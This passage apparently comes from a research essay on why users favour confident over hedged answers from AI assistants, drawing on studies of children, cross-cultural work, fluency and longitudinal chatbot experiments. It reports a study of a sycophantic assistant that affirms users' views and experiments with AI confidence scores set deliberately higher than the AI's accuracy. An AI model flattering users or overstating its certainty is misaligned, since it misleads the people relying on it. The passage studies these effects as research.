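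Questions about sport involve real chance, which limits how far these findings apply to assistants. Nobody can know tonight's score in advance, so an adviser who admits uncertainty doesn't look less informed than anyone else. But the capital of Vanuatu is a settled fact, and an assistant that gives Port Vila a 57% chance shows that it doesn't know something other people do. People might judge the assistant harshly for that even if they accept the same number in a forecast.

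Wesson's nine experiments, which used everyday phrases instead of numbers, give another reason to distinguish liking a speaker from inferring that the speaker is competent. People thought speakers who expressed more confidence were more competent, but liked them less when they expressed too much. People also relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less sure of their own answer, which makes sense if they use confidence as a substitute for knowledge they lack.

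### Who trusts confidence

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people differ in how they read confidence. If the preference came from human nature in general, most people should read it in the same way. The study gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

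People who scored low on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert. This difference appeared both when people rated one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, on topics including finance, sport and product performance. It disappeared when the situation itself seemed predictable. Reflective people apparently object to high confidence only when the facts can't support it.

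Palmeira and Heath also found that people treat varying confidence as a sign of expertise. A forecaster who is 90% sure of one outcome and 55% sure of another appears to know which cases are hard. Advisers could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as it varied more. An assistant that states every answer as settled fact doesn't show users this variation.

Earlier evidence on thinking styles seems to point the other way. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, were more likely to prefer the extreme adviser. But need for cognition is self-reported, while the Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people resist a tempting mistake, so someone can enjoy thinking and still fall for the 10-cent answer. Right-wing authoritarianism, a trait that includes deference to established authority,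 was also positively related to preferring the extreme adviser.

Need for cognitive closure, a desire for firm answers and discomfort with ambiguity, is the trait that most directly matches the claim. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire that also covers decisiveness, closed-mindedness and a liking for order and predictability. Wesson found that the effect of a speaker's confidence on people's choices depended on the type of task, and that this dependence varied with need for closure. This is evidence that the trait influences how people respond to confidence, but not that it produces a general preference for confident speakers.

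Need for closure might also affect which sources people consult. Sheveland's dissertation *A Source for All Seasons?* (2012) tested in seven studies whether people with a high need for closure prefer authorities they can consult about everything to specialists. A chat assistant resembles such an all-purpose authority, so these people could be drawn to its breadth as much as to its confident tone. An experiment would have to vary breadth and confidence separately to distinguish their effects.

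It is also unclear how many distinct traits are involved. Rautu (2018), in *Toward a Structurally-Sound Model of Uncertainty-Related Personality Traits*, lists intolerance of ambiguity, intolerance of uncertainty, uncertainty orientation, need for closure and personal need for structure among the concepts psychologists have proposed over 70 years. A study that links one of these traits to a preference for confident advice may be measuring something it shares with the others.

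Psychologists check whether a trait is stable by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores, which gives the retest reliability. High retest reliability on a need-for-closure questionnaire would show only that need for closure lasts. Researchers would also have to repeat the choice between advisers, because a person's taste in advisers could change while their need for closure stayed the same. Sah and colleagues measured each participant's reactions in a single session, as did Gaertig and Simmons in their sports studies, so their results can't show whether the same people would favour the same kind of adviser a year later.

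Poor reliability would also hide a real link. If a trait has retest reliability $R_t$ and the choice between advisers has reliability $R_c$, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_t R_c}.$$

If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.85 and a single choice had a reliability of 0.40 (both figures are invented), a true correlation of 0.50 between them would appear as 0.29. A weak correlation with a single choice therefore doesn't rule out a stable trait. Asking people to choose many times, on different topics, would make the test fairer.

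In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simulated users to test personal assistants. They assumed that people want help from software in much the same way they want it from other people, and that personality shapes the help they want. Their benchmark relies on these assumptions but doesn't test them.

### Children and confident informants

Young children preferred confident people in studies that predate chat assistants, so their preference can't have come from using them. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) reviews evidence that two-year-olds copy people who look confident more than people who look unsure. Four-year-olds can tell "know" from "think" or "guess", and prefer to learn from a speaker who sounds certain.

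The researchers then tested whether children care if a speaker's confidence is justified. In their first experiment, 502 children aged 3 to 12 watched videos of two women guessing which animal picture was in each of four boxes. One was confident ("I know it's a rabbit") and the other hesitant ("maybe a puppy?"). In one condition, both women had looked inside the boxes, so confidence was justified. In the other, neither had looked, and the children learned that both were wrong. Both women then named unfamiliar animals with confidence, and the children chose whom to believe and whom to ask.

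| Age | Chose the previously confident woman when both had looked | When neither had looked |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5–6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7 and over | 55% | 51% |

These effects are small. Even when her confidence was justified, children's choices favored the confident woman only slightly more often than chance. Their preference was stronger when they judged who was smarter. The probability that they picked her was about 72% (odds of 2.51 to 1) when both women had looked and roughly 54% when neither had. Children began to consider justification in this judgment shortly before age five.

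In pilot sessions, before the researchers told the children that both women were wrong, some explained the confident woman's answers by supposing that "she must have peeked inside before". They inferred that someone who sounds sure must have had access to the facts.

In a second experiment, both women were confident but only one had looked. Children aged 4 to 8 chose to learn from the woman who had looked 58% of the time. In a third experiment, both women hesitated, and even 7- and 8-year-olds failed to distinguish the one who had reason to be unsure from the one who had none. Children seem to recognize unjustified confidence at a younger age than justified doubt.

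Birch and colleagues describe work by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil that fits this order. Children heard one person give an exact number for the leaves on all the trees in the world, while another said that nobody could answer precisely. Only children older than nine chose the person who admitted ignorance as the better expert. Their choice could reflect suspicion of the absurdly exact number more than respect for the honest answer.

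By age five, children can give more weight to a speaker's past mistakes than to the speaker's confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), one speaker confidently stated obvious falsehoods, such as that whales live in the ground, while another hesitantly gave the right answers. Four-year-olds then chose between the two at chance, but five-year-olds preferred the hesitant speaker.

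Comparing a speaker's confidence with their accuracy takes more effort than simply trusting confidence. In an earlier study by Tenney and colleagues, 5- and 6-year-olds kept believing a witness who was confident about everything, even after learning that she had been wrong about the colour of a ball. Adults switched to a witness who had been wrong about the same detail but had said "maybe". When the researchers gave adults a second mental task at the same time, they behaved like the children. Trusting the confident speaker therefore looks like a default that people correct when they have both the evidence and the attention to do so, and someone using an assistant in a hurry may lack both.

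### Comparisons across cultures

If certainty appeals to everyone, people in different countries should respond to it similarly. Researchers could test this by building on *Good probabilistic forecasters* and checking whether recipients elsewhere give the same weight to extreme forecasts and to being on the right side of an outcome.

Cross-cultural studies have also looked at the people who make the judgments. *Probability judgment accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) compared probability judgments from China, Japan and the United States. In one study, Chinese and American participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in warm or cool climates, and said how sure they were. Li and Fang (2004), whom Sah and colleagues cite, report that respondents in Asian cultures such as China's are more overconfident than Americans, although people predict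 the opposite.

Differences in how people express confidence affect what a listener can learn from it, but they don't show whether people prefer it in others. Where people who don't know the answer often speak confidently, confidence is weaker evidence of knowledge, and a sensible listener would give it less weight. If listeners there favoured confident advisers as strongly as listeners elsewhere, that would be evidence that people like certainty for its own sake. Sah and colleagues accept that their results, from American universities, may not hold in cultures with other norms for expressing and interpreting confidence.

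In the closest evidence from assistants, Rathi and colleagues found that people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. If Japanese speakers do read some hedges as politeness, they probably learned this from the speakers around them.

### If people learned the rule from human talk

A habit that appears at age two could be learned rather than inborn. By then children have heard a lot of speech and had many chances to notice that adults who hesitate often turn out not to know. They could learn the confidence heuristic the same way they learn what "maybe" means. Most of the findings above are compatible with learning, but the learned and inborn accounts differ in their detailed predictions.

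| Finding | If certainty is attractive in itself | If people learned the rule from talk |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds copy confident people | The effect should appear with very little experience of speech | It should grow with experience, and be weaker in children whose families often sound sure and turn out wrong |
| Confident advisers lose credibility when shown to be wrong | They should keep some advantage over hesitant advisers who are also wrong | They should lose the advantage, because their confidence no longer signals knowledge |
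| People accept "57%" but mark down "I'm not sure" | People should mark down both | People should mark down only phrases they usually hear from speakers who don't know |
| Reflective thinkers distrust high confidence | They should still enjoy it, even if they judge it unwise | They should distrust it most in fields where they have seen experts hedge |
| Need for closure affects the influence of confidence | The link should remain when people know that both advisers are equally good | The link should shrink once people know this |
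| Cultures differ in how people express confidence | The preference should be similar everywhere | It should follow how well confidence predicts knowledge locally |

Researchers have tested only some of the predictions in this table. The experiments with visibly wrong advisers and with percentages favour the learned rule over a liking for certainty. The developmental evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, because no study here measured how reliable the confident speakers in a child's life had been. Testing the prediction about need for closure would also require a new experiment in which people choose between a firm and a tentative adviser after seeing proof that both are equally accurate.

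The habit of trusting confident speakers could be very stable even if people learn it in childhood. Adults have decades of experience applying it to human speakers, and it still works reasonably well with most of them. Participants in the experiments by Sah and colleagues dropped it for a particular adviser after five visible mistakes, but nothing suggests that they stopped trusting confident people in general. Tenney, in a dissertation on the social consequences of self-knowledge, similarly concluded that appearing confident helps people only when those judging them believe the confidence is warranted. Users could go on believing this about an assistant for years if its mistakes stay hidden, even if they don't like certainty for its own sake.

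## The case that the preference comes from familiarity

People who learned to trust confident speakers by talking with other people could also get used to confident answers by using chat assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day reads over 3,600 answers in a year, most of them without hedging. If that experience makes hedged answers look odd or faulty, the preference for confident ones is a familiarity effect. It should then be weaker in new users, and a year with an assistant that hedged well might reverse it.

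Familiarity with confident answers could lead users to prefer them in at least four ways. Suppose a regular user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and reads, "Probably three to four days, but I'm not certain." He may like the reply less just because he has seen that style less often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. He may find the longer sentence harder to take in and mistake the effort for a sign that the claim is doubtful, which is an effect of processing fluency (the ease with which people take in information). He may think assistants are supposed to sound confident and treat the hedge as a fault. Or he may have found that plain answers nearly always turn out right (learned reliability), so he takes the hedge as a sign that this one could be wrong.

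| Route | What wins people over | After long use of an assistant that hedges | After plain answers turn out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Wording they have met often | They come to like hedges | Little change |
| Processing fluency | Wording that is easy to read | Familiar hedges get easier to read and cost less | Little change, unless they learn to distrust smooth wording |
| A norm | Wording that matches how assistants usually sound | Hedges seem normal and boosters stand out | Little change while most assistants still sound sure |
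| Learned reliability | Wording with a good record | They like hedges if the hedges marked the doubtful answers | The preference falls |

### Repetition and ease of reading

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times each. People gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 such experiments put the average correlation between exposure and liking at 0.26, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups. A person picking between a familiar item and an unfamiliar one would choose the familiar one about 65% of the time.

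That would be a large enough bias to matter in training, but these experiments differ from chatbot use. The effect was strongest when people briefly glimpsed unfamiliar things. It usually peaked after 10 to 20 exposures, and liking sometimes fell after that as people got bored. A regular user reads more than 20 plain statements within days, so mere exposure can't easily explain a preference that keeps growing for months.

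Research on fluency covers belief as well as liking. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and a 2010 review of 51 studies by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that it raised a statement's rated truth by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

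Those studies repeated particular claims, though, while an assistant makes new claims in the same style. For fluency to explain the preference, the ease of reading "The capital of Estonia is Tallinn" would have to carry over to a plain sentence about blood pressure. Whether people take ease as a sign of truth also depends on experience. In 2007 Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easily read ones were false, and they began to judge easily read statements false. If users learned that an assistant's smoothest answers were often its worst, fluency could make them trust an answer less.

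Findings about hedges and boosters give mixed support to the fluency explanation. Boosters lengthen sentences, so on this explanation they should make replies less popular, and Zhou and colleagues did find that raters slightly favoured plain replies over boosted ones. But Kim and colleagues tested first-person and general hedges that are almost the same length and about equally easy to read, and only the first-person ones made people less keen to use the AI, probably because of their meaning.

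### The certainty people expect from machines

Users may expect an assistant to be confident before they read its answer. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments in which a total of 506 participants watched human and AI agents make decisions and reported how confident they thought each agent was. Participants considered visible behaviour, such as response speed, but they judged the AI to be more confident even when it behaved exactly like the human.

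Colombatto and Fleming found this difference for visual judgments and for general knowledge. It was smaller for categorizing emotions, a more subjective task. In a further experiment, they traced the difference to people's existing beliefs about the agents' abilities. So people seem to reason that a more capable agent must also be more confident, and to apply this to machines.

A plain statement from an assistant may sound surer than the same sentence from a colleague, which would make a hedge like "I'm not sure" stand out more. If so, estimates of how confident an assistant sounds could be too low if they are based on how readers interpret human wording.

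The expectation could instead come from calculators, which people have used for decades and which give answers without hedging. An experiment in *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with this. Fifty people played a version of the trivia game described earlier, with questions from five subjects. When answers came with moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's", participants relied on 58.5% of those about college mathematics and 49.6% of those about law. When answers were hedged, they relied on 14.6% and 7.3%. The researchers suggest that people still think of AI as a machine for calculating. Participants may also have found the mathematics harder and felt they needed more help.

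Expecting a machine to be sure is different from trusting it. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 1,059 people information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a scientist or a chatbot. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy and the scientist's information as more credible. In a separate experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data made no significant difference to either rating. Participants' earlier attitudes mattered most. If people held a strong norm against chatbots admitting any doubt, the disclaimer should have lowered the chatbot's ratings. But a general disclaimer is easier to ignore than a hedge on the specific fact someone asked for.

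### How an assistant's usual wording changes a hedge

People can also quickly form a norm for a single assistant. In another *REL-A.I.* experiment, 50 people played a trivia game with two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", for 20 of their answers. For the other ten, one agent used boosters and the other used hedges. Players again saw only the opening words of each answer.

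| | Usually confident agent | Usually unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on boosted answers | 95.2% | – |
| Relied on moderately confident answers | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Relied on hedged answers | – | 9.6% |
| Rated competence (1–5) | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Would play another round with the agent | 74% | 39.8% |

The paper's text gives 49% and 54% for the moderately confident answers instead of 52.4% and 57.4%, but both pairs differ by five points. The same phrase sounded weaker from the agent that often said "I'm certain" than from the one that often said "It could be". For three of the phrases, including "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference between the two agents was 15 to 20 points.

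This is good evidence that people judge a hedge against what they are used to hearing from the same source. If this carries over to chat assistants, users will penalize the first few hedges more from an assistant that has sounded certain for years than from one that has always hedged. A careful listener might react the same way without any bias, because an agent that says "I'm pretty sure" when it could have said "I'm certain" has probably signalled some doubt.

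The game itself may have produced the apparent strong preference for the confident agent in the last row of the table. Players could gain points only by relying on an answer. The combined figures show that they relied on the confident agent for about 67% of questions and the unsure one for about 41%, close to the shares who wanted to play with each again. They may have wanted the agent that gave them more answers to use. Players were also choosing between playing with the agent and playing alone, so nobody had to choose between the two agents.

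### Learning from right and wrong answers

People can learn how far to trust an assistant's confidence if they see whether its answers were right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Players saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether the AI had been correct. The questions had invented premises, so players couldn't know or look up the answers.

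In normal rounds the AI was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so any answer with confidence above 55% was right. Players soon bet more and judged better. The AI wasn't perfectly calibrated, since its average confidence was about 57%, well below its accuracy, but players could still learn what its numbers meant.

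One group played 60 normal rounds. Another played ten normal rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. Players who saw the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the group that played only normal rounds. Five right answers given with low confidence lowered bets less, but slowed the growth of players' winnings almost as much. Winnings grew by 4.2 cents a round after those answers, 4.0 cents after confident errors, and 5.2 cents without either.

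Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Judged correctly, up to round 40 | Judged correctly, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, players' ability to tell which answers were right nearly recovered, but their bets didn't. When the AI was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and also by about 0.5 cents on the other.

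Mere exposure is a poor explanation for these results, because players trusted the AI's confidence ratings less as they kept seeing them. Learned reliability fits the results much better. The bets measure trust in the AI imperfectly, though, because players could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet shows that players doubted their own judgment of the AI.

Other evidence suggests that people often don't revise their opinion of an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten rounds of each. After every round, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds.

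Biswas and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of an ideal learner. When the ideal learner's estimate moved by 10 points, people's ratings moved by about 5 on average. That average combines many ratings that did not change with a smaller number that moved by about 9.5 points, close to the ideal learner's 10.

Some people never changed a rating in all 30 rounds. Their estimates started about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and were no closer at the end of each task, while everyone else's error fell from about 31 points to 21. The people who never changed a rating had seen equally surprising results, so they had reason to change. That looks like inertia, which could lead people to keep preferring confident answers despite evidence against that preference. But some may have changed their minds without changing their ratings, because they rounded their answers, ignored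 small shifts or got tired of using the slider. The researchers also didn't vary how confident the AI sounded.

### What weeks of use change

Three experiments from 2026 followed people for between five days and four weeks. None varied the assistant's confidence, so they can show whether repeated use changes what people want from an assistant, but not whether it creates a preference for confident wording. Dhuliawala and colleagues varied confidence expressed in percentages, and *REL-A.I.* varied confidence expressed in words, but each experiment took place in a single session.

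*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest study, which was done with OpenAI. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice, and to text or one of two voices. Before and after the 28 days, people marked which partners they would choose for talking about personal issues, and could mark more than one. The analysis covered 981 people.

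| Assigned topic | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Chose a human before | Chose a human after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The groups differed before the study began, but the shift remained after the researchers adjusted for this. At the end of the study, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high for people with personal topics as for people with non-personal ones.

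Time spent with ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because the non-personal group also used it daily for a month and hardly changed. People seem to have become keener on AI for the kind of conversation they had practised. By analogy, a month of confident answers about recipes might not make anyone want confident answers about medicine. The study's analysis also excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because they had missed tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little, and those who remained may have liked it more from the start.

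Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then talked for five minutes with whichever one they were randomly assigned. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap came from people who had talked to a stranger and then wanted to do so again, or at least minded it less than they had expected. The published counts show that the share preferring AI fell from about 62% before the chat to 45.5% in that group, while it rose only from about 68% to 70.1% in the AI group.

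The three-week study in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, a challenging AI, or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format, and none remembered earlier conversations.

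People usually turn to friends and family for such advice more readily than to an AI. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People who used the sycophantic AI also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

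Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only how understood they felt rose over the three weeks. It rose in both the neutral and sycophantic groups, but more steeply in the sycophantic one. Mood and certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. Mere exposure should have improved the ratings more generally. The certainty ratings also concern users' own views, so they can't be used to measure how confident the assistant sounded.

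A preference for agreeable replies appeared even without weeks of use. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people three short exchanges with each kind of assistant, without labels. Afterward, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best. The order of the assistants made no difference. But most participants had presumably used chatbots before and may have brought expectations from them.

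*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of repetition. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

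With each session, people's ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14. By the fifth day, each rating had risen by more than half a point. The ratings rose at much the same rate in all three groups, so personal information didn't cause the increase. People's agreement that it is acceptable for others to share intimate information with a chatbot also rose by 0.74 points, and their agreement that it is acceptable to seek advice from one rose by 0.17.

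Those last changes are the closest thing in the three studies to a norm forming through use, but the norm concerns how people should treat chatbots, not how chatbots should sound. Akbulut and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions repeatedly or from the daily change of topic.

### Growing taste or growing knowledge

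A liking that grows with use may just reflect learning that the assistant is accurate. This is a serious problem for the familiarity account, because the same history that makes confident answers familiar also gives users evidence about them. Biswas and colleagues' ideal learner shows how far evidence alone can go. Let $p_0$ be a user's starting belief that an answer will be right, *S* the number of answers that this belief is worth, *r* the right answers seen since then and *w* the wrong ones. The new belief is

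$$p = \frac{S p_0 + r}{S + r + w}.$$

Suppose a user starts with a 70% estimate that a plain answer will be right, and gives that estimate the weight of ten answers. After 100 plain answers, 90 of them right, the estimate rises to 97 ÷ 110, or 88%. The user now has a good reason to favour plain answers, without having acquired a taste for how they sound.

Learning can look like a stubborn habit. After 1,000 correct answers, five mistakes in a row lower this user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 99.7% to 99.2%. The same five mistakes would lower a newcomer's estimate from 70% to 47%. The long-time user's small adjustment is correct, provided the assistant's accuracy hasn't changed.

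Users overestimate accuracy when they miss errors. Suppose 20 of 100 plain answers are wrong and the user notices five. If the user counts the other 15 as right, they will put the chance that a plain answer is right at 93%, when the true record would give 79%. The preference then rests on sound reasoning from an inaccurate record, and better feedback should weaken it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) offers some support. Most participants who got help judging whether an AI's confidence was justified noticed that it was miscalibrated. Their average trust in an overconfident AI's confidence scores was 4.18, compared with 4.92 among people without the help. Trust in an underconfident AI's scores was also lower with the help, at 4.26 compared with 4.91.

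The longer studies are fairly consistent with users learning about the chatbot, but probably not about its accuracy. Few people can find out within five days whether relationship advice was right. Participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues rated the chatbot's replies as no more appropriate on the fifth day than on the first, yet they thought it was more competent. Five equally good conversations could justify that change, since they are better evidence than one, but growing ease with the chatbot would produce the same ratings.

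Confidence can appeal to people who have little experience with a particular assistant. Fregosi and colleagues found that people rated an unfamiliar AI's suggestions as more useful when it seemed sure. The participants could have learned that reaction from other assistants or from other people.

Comparing long-time users with newcomers won't establish whether familiarity causes the preference for confident answers. Assistants have become more accurate as people have got used to them, so long-time users have both a longer habit and more reason to trust what they read. People who disliked the confident tone may also have stopped using assistants early, which would leave long-time users who had liked it from the start.

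## Experiments that could tell stable preference from familiarity

To find out whether familiarity makes people favour confident answers, researchers have to change what people are used to and see whether their choices follow. A simple model shows which changes would be informative. Suppose someone compares two replies with the same content, one confident and one hedged, and chooses the confident one with probability *P*. Then

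$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + gE + dB.$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing the confident reply, which is 0 when both replies are equally likely to be chosen. On the right, *a* is a stable taste for confident wording. *E* is the proportion of confident replies among the assistant replies the person has recently read, and *g* is how strongly this exposure affects the choice. *B* is the accuracy advantage the person thinks confident replies have, and *d* is the weight the person gives it. Someone who believes that confident replies are right 90% of the time and hedged ones 70% has a *B* of 0.2.

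Suppose 90% of the replies people read today are confident, and people choose the confident reply 65% of the time. Those choices determine only the combined effect of stable preference and familiarity, which is 0.62 in log-odds. The invented values below show three ways to reach that total.

| Explanation | Values | Today | If *E* falls to 0.3 | If *B* falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable taste | *a* = 0.62, *g* = 0, *B* = 0 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
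| Familiarity | *a* = −0.28, *g* = 1, *B* = 0 | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Inference about accuracy | *a* = 0, *g* = 0, *d* = 3.1, *B* = 0.2 | 65% | 65% | 50% |

Collecting more of today's choices wouldn't help distinguish the explanations, because *E* hardly varies while most assistants sound sure. The explanations predict different choices only when *E* or *B* changes. If *E* falls to 0.3, the familiarity values give −0.28 + 0.3 = 0.02, a nearly even choice.

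A trial could compare one group at *E* = 0.9 with another at *E* = 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between choice rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. For 65% and 50.5%, that is roughly 180 people per group if each makes one choice. If each person made ten choices, and any two choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, about 50 per group would be enough.

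A trial of this size could miss a weaker effect. With 180 people per group, even a result of no difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10 percentage points in each direction. Researchers therefore need a larger sample to conclude that the preference is stable than to detect a big familiarity effect.

### Habits and lasting differences between people

Heavy users of chat assistants have probably read more confident replies than light users, but comparing the two groups can't by itself show whether familiarity creates a preference for such replies. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that those who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. Using it may have built their trust, or students who already trusted it may have used it more.

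Economists have long worked on this problem. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) notes that people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. He calls this pattern true state dependence if the experience changed them, and spurious state dependence if they differed from other people all along.

Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means the event happens. In the spurious case, each person has an urn with its own fixed mix of colours and puts the ball back after every draw. In the true case, everyone starts with the same urn, but each red draw adds more red balls.

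Stable preferences can produce what looks like a habit. Suppose half of all users have a 90% chance of choosing the confident reply every time, and the other half have a 40% chance. The average is 65%, and nobody's choices affect their later ones. Yet people who chose the confident reply once will choose it next time in 75% of cases, compared with 47% for people who chose the hedged one, because a larger share of those who chose the confident reply come from the half that prefers it more strongly.

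Heckman's remedy is to follow the same people over time and give each of them a separate baseline in the analysis. Let $y_{it}$ be 1 if person *i* chooses the confident reply on occasion *t*, and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the model is

$$y_{it} = \phi_i + \delta\sum_{t'<t} y_{it'} + u_{it},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the person's own baseline, *δ* is the effect of each earlier confident choice and $u_{it}$ is chance. With a single baseline for everyone, lasting differences between people would inflate *δ*. Heckman applied a more elaborate version to married women's employment. Past work had an important effect on present work among women past their childbearing years and a weak one among younger women. Estimates that handled lasting differences badly greatly overstated the effect.

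In some cases, even a complete record of everyone's choices can't separate stable preference from familiarity. Suppose each person has an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and returns every ball they draw along with another of the same colour. The chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw and 2/3 after one red draw. In a second population, the urns' contents never change, and every mix of colours is equally common. Someone there who has drawn red once also has a 2/3 chance of drawing it again, and the two populations produce the same patterns however long people draw. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the contents of some urns themselves.

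In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied the packaged goods that Americans bought after moving to another state. Migrants and lifelong residents of the same state face the same shops, prices and advertising, so differences in what they buy probably reflect their pasts. About 60% of the gap between the old and new states' buying patterns closed as soon as people moved. The rest closed slowly, with half of it remaining after 20 years. Brand preferences explained 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

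For example, suppose 70% of buyers in one state and 30% in another choose a brand of coffee. Among people who move from the first state to the second, the share choosing that brand would drop at once to about 46% and would still be about 38% two decades later. A preference can therefore last for decades and still come from past exposure. If people kept choosing confident replies after a month with a hedging assistant, that would show that the preference changes slowly, but not that they would have had it without past exposure to confident replies.

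Habit can also affect choices even after good controls for taste. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, adjusted flexibly for differences between shoppers and found that they still tended to rebuy the same brand. Loyalty created by past purchases fitted the data better than search or learning about the products. Learning probably matters more with assistants, since every answer is new and some are wrong.

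A field experiment on search engines more closely resembles choosing an assistant. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. Of those, 33% stayed with Bing when they later had to choose without payment.

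People who accepted the money may have been less attached to Google from the start, so the 33% may exaggerate the effect of trying Bing. About 19% of everyone who received the offer ended up choosing Bing (0.58 × 0.33), still far more than 1.2%. Among those who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Two weeks of exposure changed people's choices, but many must have given both reasons, so their answers don't show how much of the change was due to learning and how much to habit. An experiment on confident wording would have the same problem unless it varied exposure and evidence about accuracy separately.

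### Weeks with a hedging or a confident assistant

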